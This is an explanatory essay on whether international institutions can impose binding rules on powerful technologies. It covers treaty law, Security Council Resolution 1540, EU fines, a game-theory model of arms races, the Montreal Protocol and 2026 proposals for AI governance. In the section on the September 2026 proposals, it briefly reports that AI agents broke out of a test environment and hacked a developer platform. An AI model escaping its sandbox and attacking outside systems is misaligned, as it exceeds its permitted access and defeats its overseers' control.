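# Whether the UN, the EU and other international institutions can make and enforce binding rules on powerful technologies

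## Binding rules, enforcement and competitive races

International institutions are organisations that states set up by agreement to act together. The United Nations (UN), with 193 member states, is the largest. The European Union (EU) has 27, but its members have given it far more legal power. Since 1945 states have used such bodies to write rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they are now arguing about autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). Such technologies are hard to regulate because a state or company may gain a great deal by developing or using them while its rivals hold back.

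Scholars disagree on whether international rules can hold under competitive pressure. Some think treaties can bind states even then. Sceptics reply that no state will accept, or keep to, a limit on something that gives it an advantage. Others expect a rule to last as long as the leading powers are willing to enforce it. Still others look to markets, where a regulator can make compliance a condition of sale.

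A rule is binding if its subjects have a legal duty to follow it, whether or not anyone can force them to. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for declarations, codes and standards that carry political weight but create no legal duty. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, classed most international AI initiatives up to then as soft law, including the G7's Hiroshima Process.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

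The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty that took effect in 1980, sets out rules for making treaties that are based on states' consent. Diplomats first negotiate a text and then adopt it. At a conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Arms control negotiators often work by consensus instead, so a single objection is enough to stop a text. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind any state.

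A representative then signs. Some treaties take effect on signature alone, but important ones usually also require ratification, a later act by which the state tells the others that it consents to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, governments commonly seek approval from their parliaments. States that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Signing alone obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that signed a ban on stockpiling a weapon and then built a stockpile before ratifying would find that hard to defend.

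A treaty enters into force on the terms it contains, often after a set number of states ratify it. The parties must then carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that never consented has no obligations under the treaty, but it may have the same duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

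A state can also consent to only part of a treaty. When it signs or ratifies, it may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A reservation also changes what other parties owe the state that made it. If state A exempts its ports from inspection, state B need not open its own ports to A's inspectors, though B and C still owe each other inspections. A state that raises no objection within twelve months has accepted the reservation. Amendments likewise bind only the parties that accept them, so a treaty revised for a new generation of technology can end up with two groups of parties under different duties.

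A state may lawfully leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A government that wants to leave because circumstances have changed must show that the change was unforeseen, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and that the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Most exit clauses make that argument unnecessary. Once withdrawal takes effect, the government is released from further obligations under the treaty.

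A party that stays in a treaty but violates a provision essential to its purpose commits what the Convention calls a material breach. If all the other parties agree, they may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all parties. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement. This applies most clearly to disarmament treaties, since a state that has given up a weapon is in a very different position once its neighbour builds one. The Convention does not provide for fines.

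### What the UN can order

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly has little power to bind members. Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter let it discuss almost anything and "make recommendations", so a resolution calling for a ban on a weapon is non-binding soft law, however large the majority. The main exception is the UN's expenses, which the Assembly divides among the members. They must pay their shares, and a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote.

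The Security Council, by contrast, can make decisions that bind all UN members, which agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry them out. It has fifteen members, of whom five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and ten serve two-year terms. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic ties. If it judges those inadequate, it may turn to military action. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, write that such decisions override a state's other international obligations, and that lawyers dispute whether any court can review them. They also note that the Charter's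 plan for members to place armed forces at the Council's disposal has not been carried out. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to act.

Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. A veto can also block enforcement of judgments by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. UN members undertake to comply with the Court's judgments in their own cases, but if the loser refuses, the winner's recourse is the Security Council.

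A veto can weaken the enforcement of a rule that already exists. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea for its nuclear and missile programmes, and a panel of UN experts monitored them until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2024. Ta Nea's *Στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ τα πυρηνικά της Β. Κορέας* (2026) describes a Council meeting in spring 2026 at which the head of a private research group, the Open Source Centre, showed satellite images of ships said to be loading banned cargo in North Korea. The United States asked for the panel to be restored, while China and Russia wanted looser restrictions. The sanctions are still binding, but the UN no longer has the panel that looked for breaches.

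### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council normally acts on a particular crisis, but by 2004 it had twice made general law for every state. Resolution 1373 dealt with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the better example for technology, aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private actors. President George W. Bush announced the idea to the General Assembly in 2003. The American draft then circulated among the five permanent members for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. More than thirty states from outside the Council commented at an open meeting on 22 April 2004, and six days later all fifteen members voted in favour.

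Acting under Chapter VII, the Council "Decides that all States shall" give no support to non-state actors who seek such weapons. States must also adopt and enforce laws that prohibit those actors from making, acquiring, moving or using them. They must account for dangerous materials, guard them physically, police their borders and control exports, with civil or criminal penalties for violations. The resolution's footnote defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read as covering an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without a permit. These duties took effect for all states on the same day without ratification by any parliament, even for states that had joined no weapons treaty.

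Several states disliked the method. India accepted that a treaty might take too long but objected to fifteen states legislating for the world and then checking the results, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII could later serve to justify force. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, and the United States agreed that the resolution was "not about enforcement". The duties are therefore binding, but the resolution sets no penalty for breaching them, and any permanent member could veto a later decision to impose one.

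The Council also set up a committee of its own members to follow progress and asked every state for a first report within six months. By November 2025, more than twenty-one years later, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The committee works mostly by invitation and advice. In the preceding year it visited four states at their request, and its new guide to export controls is voluntary. Its mandate runs to November 2032, and *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes preparations for a comprehensive review in 2027.

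Resolution 1540 placed relatively little burden on the five states that could have blocked it. It mainly targeted private actors, and one complaint at the open meeting was that it left the five's own arsenals alone. A similar resolution on a technology that the five are racing to develop would require each of them to let through a limit on itself. Some Council members have shown interest in new technology. At the March 2026 briefing on 1540, China's envoy, Fu Cong, called for global governance frameworks on AI, gene editing and synthetic biology, and in the same speech attacked the abuse of export controls (People's Daily Online, *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation*, 2026). Even texts without legal force can be hard to agree on. In September 2026 members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, a weaker text than a resolution, and talks over its references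 to specific groups and to new technology were reportedly tense (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

### Why EU law is different

The EU also began with treaties that states chose to ratify, and a member can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. But on most subjects, a large enough majority of governments, together with the European Parliament, can pass a law that the outvoted governments must apply. Article 288 of the EU's founding treaty (European Union, 2012, consolidated text) sets out how binding each type of EU act is. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive binds each state to a result and lets it choose the means. A decision binds those it is addressed to, and recommendations are not binding.

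EU regulations are directly applicable, which means that a company in Lyon has to obey them without France passing a law of its own. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is one such regulation. A few regulations do not apply in every member state because some states have negotiated opt-outs, according to *European Union regulations*, an official summary on EUR-Lex.

UN treaties seldom impose duties on companies directly. Baker expects any binding AI regime to apply to private laboratories mainly through the domestic law of the participating states. Even if a treaty did place duties on corporations, states would probably still have to enforce them.

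The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act directly against companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, which risked a quarrel with the United States, according to Digital Journal's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026). It can also give orders before a case is finished. In June 2026 it issued an interim decision telling Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026).

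Permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot veto EU fines, but companies can appeal them, which can take years, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.343 billion for using its Android phone system to entrench its search engine. Among other things, Google required phone makers to install Google Search and the Chrome browser if they wanted its app store. The EU's lower court upheld most of the findings in September 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice rejected the last main appeal in July 2026, eight years after the fine, according to Dir.bg's *Кои са петте най-големи глоби, налагани на технологични гиганти от ЕС*, a Bulgarian survey of the largest such penalties.

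### Compliance, effectiveness and enforcement

Arguments about international rules often go wrong because people use "compliance" and "enforcement" interchangeably. Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever the reason. A landlocked state with no navy complies with a ban on nuclear-armed submarines, even though the ban doesn't change what it does.

A rule's effectiveness is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a treaty allows each party 100 missiles, and a state that would otherwise have built 500 builds 130. The state is in breach, but it has built 370 fewer missiles because of the treaty.

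Enforcement means penalizing those who break a rule with fines, trade measures, sanctions or force. The €890 million fine on Google is an example.

The 185 reports under Resolution 1540 show that governments complied with the duty to report, but they are much weaker evidence that the resolution was effective, because weapons treaties already required some of the same controls and some governments would have adopted them anyway. The number of penalties can also mislead. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission had by early December 2026 made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but fined only three firms, the retailers Temu and AliExpress and the social network X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission timid. It answers that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services more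 than fines. That same week it closed a case against Meta after the company promised to make illegal content easier to report. Few fines could mean that enforcement is weak or that the threat of a fine is enough to make companies comply.

### A race between two states

In a competitive race, each side fears losing more by holding back alone than by pressing on. A small example shows why a promise may not stop such a race, and how large a penalty would have to be. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to develop a dangerous technology. The example uses invented scores for how well each state does.

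| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives A 1 more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position. Both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty changes the payoffs in the table only if a party loses something by breaking it.

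Now suppose that a state which races gets caught with probability *p* and then pays a penalty *F*, measured in the same units. Its expected penalty is *p* × *F*. Racing now brings 4 − *pF* against a rival who holds back and 1 − *pF* against a rival who races, compared with 3 and 0 for restraint. In both cases holding back pays only if

*p* × *F* > 1.

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed 2. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, it has to exceed 10. A penalty of 1 or less never deters cheating, even when detection is certain.

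Detection must also lead to a penalty. With a 90% chance of discovery and a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 4.5, which is more than enough to deter racing. If the body in charge would act on only one discovery in five, because a veto or an alliance usually gets in the way, the expected penalty drops to 0.9 and racing becomes worthwhile again. The same reasoning applies to companies. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, according to the news report *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). A firm that put its chance of paying the maximum at one half would face an expected fine of 3% of turnover, so considering only the fine, a breach worth more than that would be profitable. The firm could also be ordered to change its conduct.

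The size of the prize matters more than any factor considered so far. Suppose the lone racer gets 10 instead of 4, as might happen with a technology that gives its first owner a lasting lead, and the other scores stay the same. Against a rival who holds back, racing now brings 10 − *pF* and restraint still brings 3, so the expected penalty must exceed 7 to deter racing. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be above 14, compared with just above 2 before.

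An expected penalty above 1 is still enough to make a state hold back if its rival races. An expected penalty of 3, say, therefore leaves each state wanting to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, racing brings A an average of 10*q* + (1 − *q*) before any penalty and holding back brings 3*q*, so holding back is better only if the expected penalty *pF* exceeds 1 + 6*q*. This threshold is 1 when A is sure that B will race, 4 when A thinks the odds are even, and 7 when A is sure that B will hold back. With the bigger prize, the temptation to race therefore grows with A's trust in B, whereas in the original race the threshold was 1 whatever A believed.

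Rewards can partly replace penalties. If a state that holds back also receives a benefit worth *r*, the condition for holding back when its rival does too becomes *pF* + *r* > 7. Baker suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which leading states would share the technology's benefits with those that keep to the rules.

Treaty law lets the other parties stop holding back once one has cheated. This remedy can't deter cheating in a race that happens only once. If the race repeats and breaches are detected at once, a cheat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 in every round. If *w* is the chance of another round, restraint is at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least 1/3, or at least 7/9 with a prize of 10. If winning the first round would put the winner permanently ahead, *w* is close to zero, and the others can respond by racing only after the race is over.

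## The case that treaties can bind powerful technologies

People who think treaties can hold in a competitive race usually point to how governments ordinarily behave. Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. Planes cross borders under agreed rules, and governments that dislike each other keep their embassies open. Henkin doubted that fear of punishment explained much of this. A state that breaks one agreement makes its partners doubt its other promises, and officials who apply a rule every day stop asking whether to follow it. He accepted that governments break rules when they expect to gain more than they lose. But he thought they usually lose more than sceptics assume, even without a world police force.

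James Goldston makes a recent version of the argument in *Trump has made the case for International Law*, a comment on the war in Iran. He writes that states mostly obey the rules on trade, fishing and the environment because predictability serves their interests. He also says some leaders now openly reject restraint, and quotes President Donald Trump: "I don't need international law."

Governments may promise mainly what they already intended to do, so their compliance is weaker evidence that treaties bind them than it looks. Statistical studies of treaties have tried to correct for this. Henkin's observation still counts against the idea that states ignore rules whenever nobody can force them to comply.

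### Why breaches happen

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Air Force official, argued that a state normally joins a treaty intending to keep it. Its diplomats helped write the text, so the duties already suit it fairly well. Deciding afresh every week whether to comply would also take up a great deal of officials' time.

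The Chayeses attributed most breaches to unclear wording or lack of means. A treaty may ban "developing" a weapon without specifying whether a computer simulation counts, so two governments can read it differently in good faith. Another government may accept a limit on a chemical but have no customs laboratory that can identify it. Some duties also take years to carry out, so a state can be in breach for a while as it works toward compliance. The Chayeses accepted that deliberate violations occur but thought them rare.

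If that is right, sanctions are the wrong tool for most cases. They hurt the states that impose them, take a long time to organise and fall mainly on weak countries. The Chayeses preferred what they called management: regular reports, reviews in which a government must explain its figures, technical and financial help, and a procedure for settling disputes over the treaty's wording. The pressure to comply comes from states' dependence on international bodies for trade, credit, air travel and much else. A state has a lot to lose if the others stop treating it as a member in good standing.

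In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, described how international rules become part of a country's own law and politics. Governments, companies, campaigners and courts first deal with each other over a rule, and in doing so produce an interpretation of it. That interpretation then enters domestic law, official routine and political argument, and from that point the state's own institutions defend it.

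A dispute over missile defence fits this account. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Former negotiators objected, as did senators, who said the Senate had approved a different treaty. Congress restricted funding for such tests, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993. No foreign government had to impose a penalty. But the rule's domestic defenders could not prevent the United States from lawfully leaving the treaty in 2002, after six months' notice.

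Critics complain that Koh never explains why officials get into the habit of obeying a rule that works against their country's interests. The legal scholar Monica Hakimi calls his theory foundational but objects to the whole debate's assumption that international law matters only so far as it brings about the results it prescribes. For a dangerous technology, though, most people care mainly about those results.

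### The ozone treaty

The strongest precedent for this view is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

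In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal that industrial countries would halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including every UN member.

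The Montreal Protocol's drafters used trade restrictions to address the risk that countries would stay out and attract CFC factories from those that joined. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties and later stop exporting to them, and the ban then spread to goods such as refrigerators that contained the gases. A non-party could escape these limits by showing that it met the protocol's targets.

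Poorer countries had done little of the damage and did not want to pay for more expensive equipment. The protocol gave them ten extra years, but this did not satisfy India or China. So in London in 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching a factory or a product line to another chemical. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and richer countries have since paid the fund more than $4 billion.

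The parties can also tighten limits on a chemical already on the list by changing its timetable through an "adjustment", which binds every party about six months after notification. Bringing a new chemical under control requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice they have agreed by consensus, but a single objector knows that it could be outvoted.

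The parties soon used these procedures. At the London meeting, they replaced the 50% cut agreed in 1987 with a full phase-out by 2000, and two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* describes this readiness to adapt, guided by the protocol's expert panels, as the key to its success. In 2016, in Kigali, the parties extended the system to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

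The protocol's procedure for breaches resembles what the Chayeses recommended. A government that expects to miss a target can report itself to a committee of ten parties, which looks for the cause and proposes a remedy. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties accepted a delay, put conditions on Russia's CFC exports, and supported international aid for closing its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia had a practical reason to cooperate, since the parties could have withheld the aid or suspended its trading rights.

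The Montreal Protocol was also effective. According to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, it demonstrably prevented large and widespread ozone losses, and the ozone layer shows signs of recovery.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 breach

The Montreal Protocol required every party to stop making CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, by 2010. Governments reported almost no production. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

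They could tell from the air alone. CFC-11 leaves the atmosphere slowly, with an average lifetime of roughly 50 years. If *B* is the amount in the air, *T* the lifetime and *E* the yearly emissions, then

yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/*T*.

In round figures close to the real ones, *B* is 5 million tonnes, so about 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes a year, emissions must be 55,000 tonnes a year. If the fall then slows to 30,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 70,000. Montzka's team saw such a slowdown, and *Unfinished business* puts the rise in emissions at about 15,000 tonnes a year, or 30%.

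Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFC-11, and scientists know neither the exact leak rate nor the exact lifetime of the gas in the atmosphere. According to *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, this uncertainty has limited attempts to measure illegal emissions. But leaks from a shrinking stock of old equipment should decline over time, and *Unfinished business* concluded that only new production in violation of the Montreal Protocol could explain the increase in emissions.

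Finding the source took another year. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas back from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and found the increase concentrated around Shandong and Hebei provinces. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes about 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government, which had at first disputed the scale of the problem, raided workshops, destroyed equipment and expanded its own monitoring. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the breach.

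The parties imposed no sanctions on China, so the episode fits the Chayeses' argument that exposure, explanation and domestic action can correct a breach. It was also a fairly easy case, because the offenders were mostly small firms saving money on foam and Beijing gained no lead over a rival by protecting them. Even so, the breach went undetected for about six years, and one side could win a technology race in less time than that.

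The protocol has other gaps. It lets factories produce CFCs if they use the whole output as an ingredient for another chemical, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to growing production through that route. Emissions of HCFC-141b, a replacement for CFC-11 in foam, also rose between 2017 and 2021. Developing countries are allowed to use HCFC-141b until 2030, so a rise in its emissions is weaker evidence of a breach than it was for CFC-11.

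### Why Montreal held and Kyoto did not

The Kyoto Protocol worked less well than we would expect if states generally kept their promises. Governments adopted it in 1997 to limit greenhouse gases. It set binding limits on industrial countries' emissions, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, went far over its limit and withdrew in 2012.

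Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because no world government can compel states. Each state must prefer to join and comply, given what the others are doing.

He found that Montreal met this condition partly because the United States had so much to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1987 treaty would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly from cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, and cost it $21 billion. Cutting CFCs unilaterally would still have brought the United States $1,363 billion in benefits at the same cost. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country that restrains itself alone always loses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared these figures with an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and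 bring it about $12 billion in benefits.

Trade limits did the rest, by changing the choice for countries that had less to gain. Suppose ten equal countries trade with one another. Cutting CFCs costs each of them 2, and losing trade with any one country costs 1. Members do not trade with outsiders. A country with *k* other countries already inside loses *k* by staying out. By joining, it loses 2 for the cuts and 9 − *k* for its trade with those still outside. Joining is cheaper when

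2 + (9 − *k*) < *k*,

which means when *k* is 6 or more. With five others inside, staying out costs 5 and joining costs 6. With six inside, staying out costs 6 and joining costs 5, so the country joins, and its joining makes isolation more expensive for the rest. Without the trade limits, staying out would always save 2.

A treaty that threatens non-members with trade restrictions needs a large group at the start. The Montreal Protocol therefore required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The threat was also believable because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the restrictions, their CFC producers could have moved to countries without limits and sold the gases back to them.

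Kyoto had no comparable threat. A country that exceeded its emissions limit would have the excess, plus 30%, deducted from its next allowance. But governments still had to negotiate the next set of limits, so an offender could ask for a generous allowance or refuse to take part. Barrett also doubted that Montreal's trade restrictions would work for climate, since almost every product takes energy to make and restricting them all would disrupt most of world trade.

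Barrett also concludes that treaties can bind, but for a partly different reason. Henkin and the Chayeses rely mostly on states' general tendency to comply, while Barrett argues that states comply because negotiators made breaking the treaty expensive. The threat of trade limits worked largely without being carried out, so a history of the protocol that counts only penalties would miss its effect.

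### Were substitutes the real reason?

The standard objection to the ozone precedent is that the problem was easy. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Those companies could sell the replacements, often at a higher price. *Unfinished business* describes both facts as common explanations for the protocol's success. On this reading, the treaty formalized a change of product that the industry was ready to make.

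Some substitutes for CFCs came only after governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to limit the chemicals. DuPont had wound down most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when American regulation seemed to be stalling, and resumed it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. In 1987 no replacement was on the market at scale for the main uses of CFCs in refrigeration and foam. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the Montreal meeting. Electronics firms, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, then found that some boards could be washed with water-based cleaners or did not need cleaning at all. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty's limits, together with expert panels drawn largely from industry, produced much of this innovation.

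The reply has limits. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so negotiators knew that the target was probably reachable. And people wanted CFCs only for what they did, such as keeping food cold in a refrigerator.

Advanced AI also has few producers, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models, but it has no obvious equivalent of the substitute gas. A safer but weaker system doesn't help a government that wants one stronger than its rival's. A supporter of a treaty could answer that the treaty might restrict the release of untested models rather than AI itself, so that tested models would be the replacement product. That works as long as testing takes little time compared with the lead a company or state hopes to win.

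### How a framework convention adds protocols

The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol are also the model for a type of treaty that several governments now want for AI. A framework convention sets a general aim, establishes regular meetings of the parties and a small secretariat, and usually requires states to share information. It leaves the more demanding duties to protocols, which are separate treaties made under the convention. States normally have to join the convention before they can join a protocol, but they can join the convention and refuse every protocol. Each protocol is ratified separately, enters into force on its own date, and binds only its own parties.

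A framework convention lets governments start before they agree on numerical limits. On ozone, they agreed on the first cuts two and a half years after the convention. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, they took five years to write the Kyoto Protocol and just over seven more to bring it into force. The 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, under the convention on air pollution in Europe and North America, took almost six years to enter into force, and the United States signed it without ratifying it. A framework convention can therefore lead to strict limits or to little more than a forum for talks.

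A treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024. El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, from September 2026, describes it as the first legally binding treaty on AI. The EU had ratified the convention in May, but the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

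### The proposals of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken out of tests. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Koh, who had earlier described how states take outside rules into their own law, and Beatrice Walton responded on 16 September with *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), which called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

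Five days later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to scientific expertise. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

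Newspapers gave different totals for the signatories. The Finnish president's office lists 22, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the statement, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

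The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had vowed to prevent the "destruction" of the AI industry. The statement never uses the word "binding", although the newspaper described it as a call for binding measures. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the statement creates no agency or global testing regime and leaves the thresholds undefined. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

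Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". This was more cautious than the headline of Garekar's (2026) report, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, suggests. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He wanted testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do and a way to intervene when they misbehave, and he compared common rules to traffic lights that drivers understand in every city. He also wanted all states to have a real stake, including those without advanced models or large armies. Turkey's president made a similar appeal for a common legal framework.

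The proposals resemble the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol. They offer a forum, shared information and help for poorer countries, alongside the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. They don't limit trade with countries that stay out, though according to Barrett such limits made the ozone treaty self-enforcing. LaForge and Orr come closer to that model, suggesting that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits.

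Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, sees no technical obstacle to a treaty. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* she points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties let each other inspect their research stations without notice, and says that lawyers can turn almost any agreed aim or red line into workable rules. She thinks the political will to regulate is missing. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, opposes the treaty approach. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He thinks the EU and the United States could act sooner by enforcing existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

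## The case that states will not be bound where a technology gives them an edge

Vöneky thinks lawyers could write an AI treaty if governments wanted one. Opponents of binding rules have two explanations of why governments don't, and politicians often use both in a single speech. The first is a prediction that states will refuse to limit a technology that makes them stronger than their rivals, or will accept a limit and break it. The second is a judgement that a global regulator would be bad even if states agreed to create it, because it would know too little, serve the industry or hold too much power, and because governments should answer to their own citizens. A person can believe either without the other, so a campaigner who wants a world AI agency may still expect the great powers to block it.

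### Mearsheimer's prediction

The best-known version of the prediction comes from John Mearsheimer, a University of Chicago political scientist of the "realist" school, which explains world politics by competition for power. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) concluded that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some means of attacking the others, and that no state can be certain of another's intentions, which can change quickly. He also assumes that states want above all to survive and that they act rationally to that end, though they sometimes miscalculate.

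None of these assumptions alone makes states compete, he writes, but together they do. A state that others might attack and that has nobody to call for help must protect itself, and it is safest when it is stronger than every other state. So when a government considers an agreement, it asks whether its rival will gain more than it does. It also worries about cheating, especially in military matters, where a violation can quickly shift the balance of power.

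Joseph Grieco, another realist, put the worry about gains into a formula in 1988. If *V* is what a state gets from an agreement and *W* is what its partner gets, the agreement's value to the state is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

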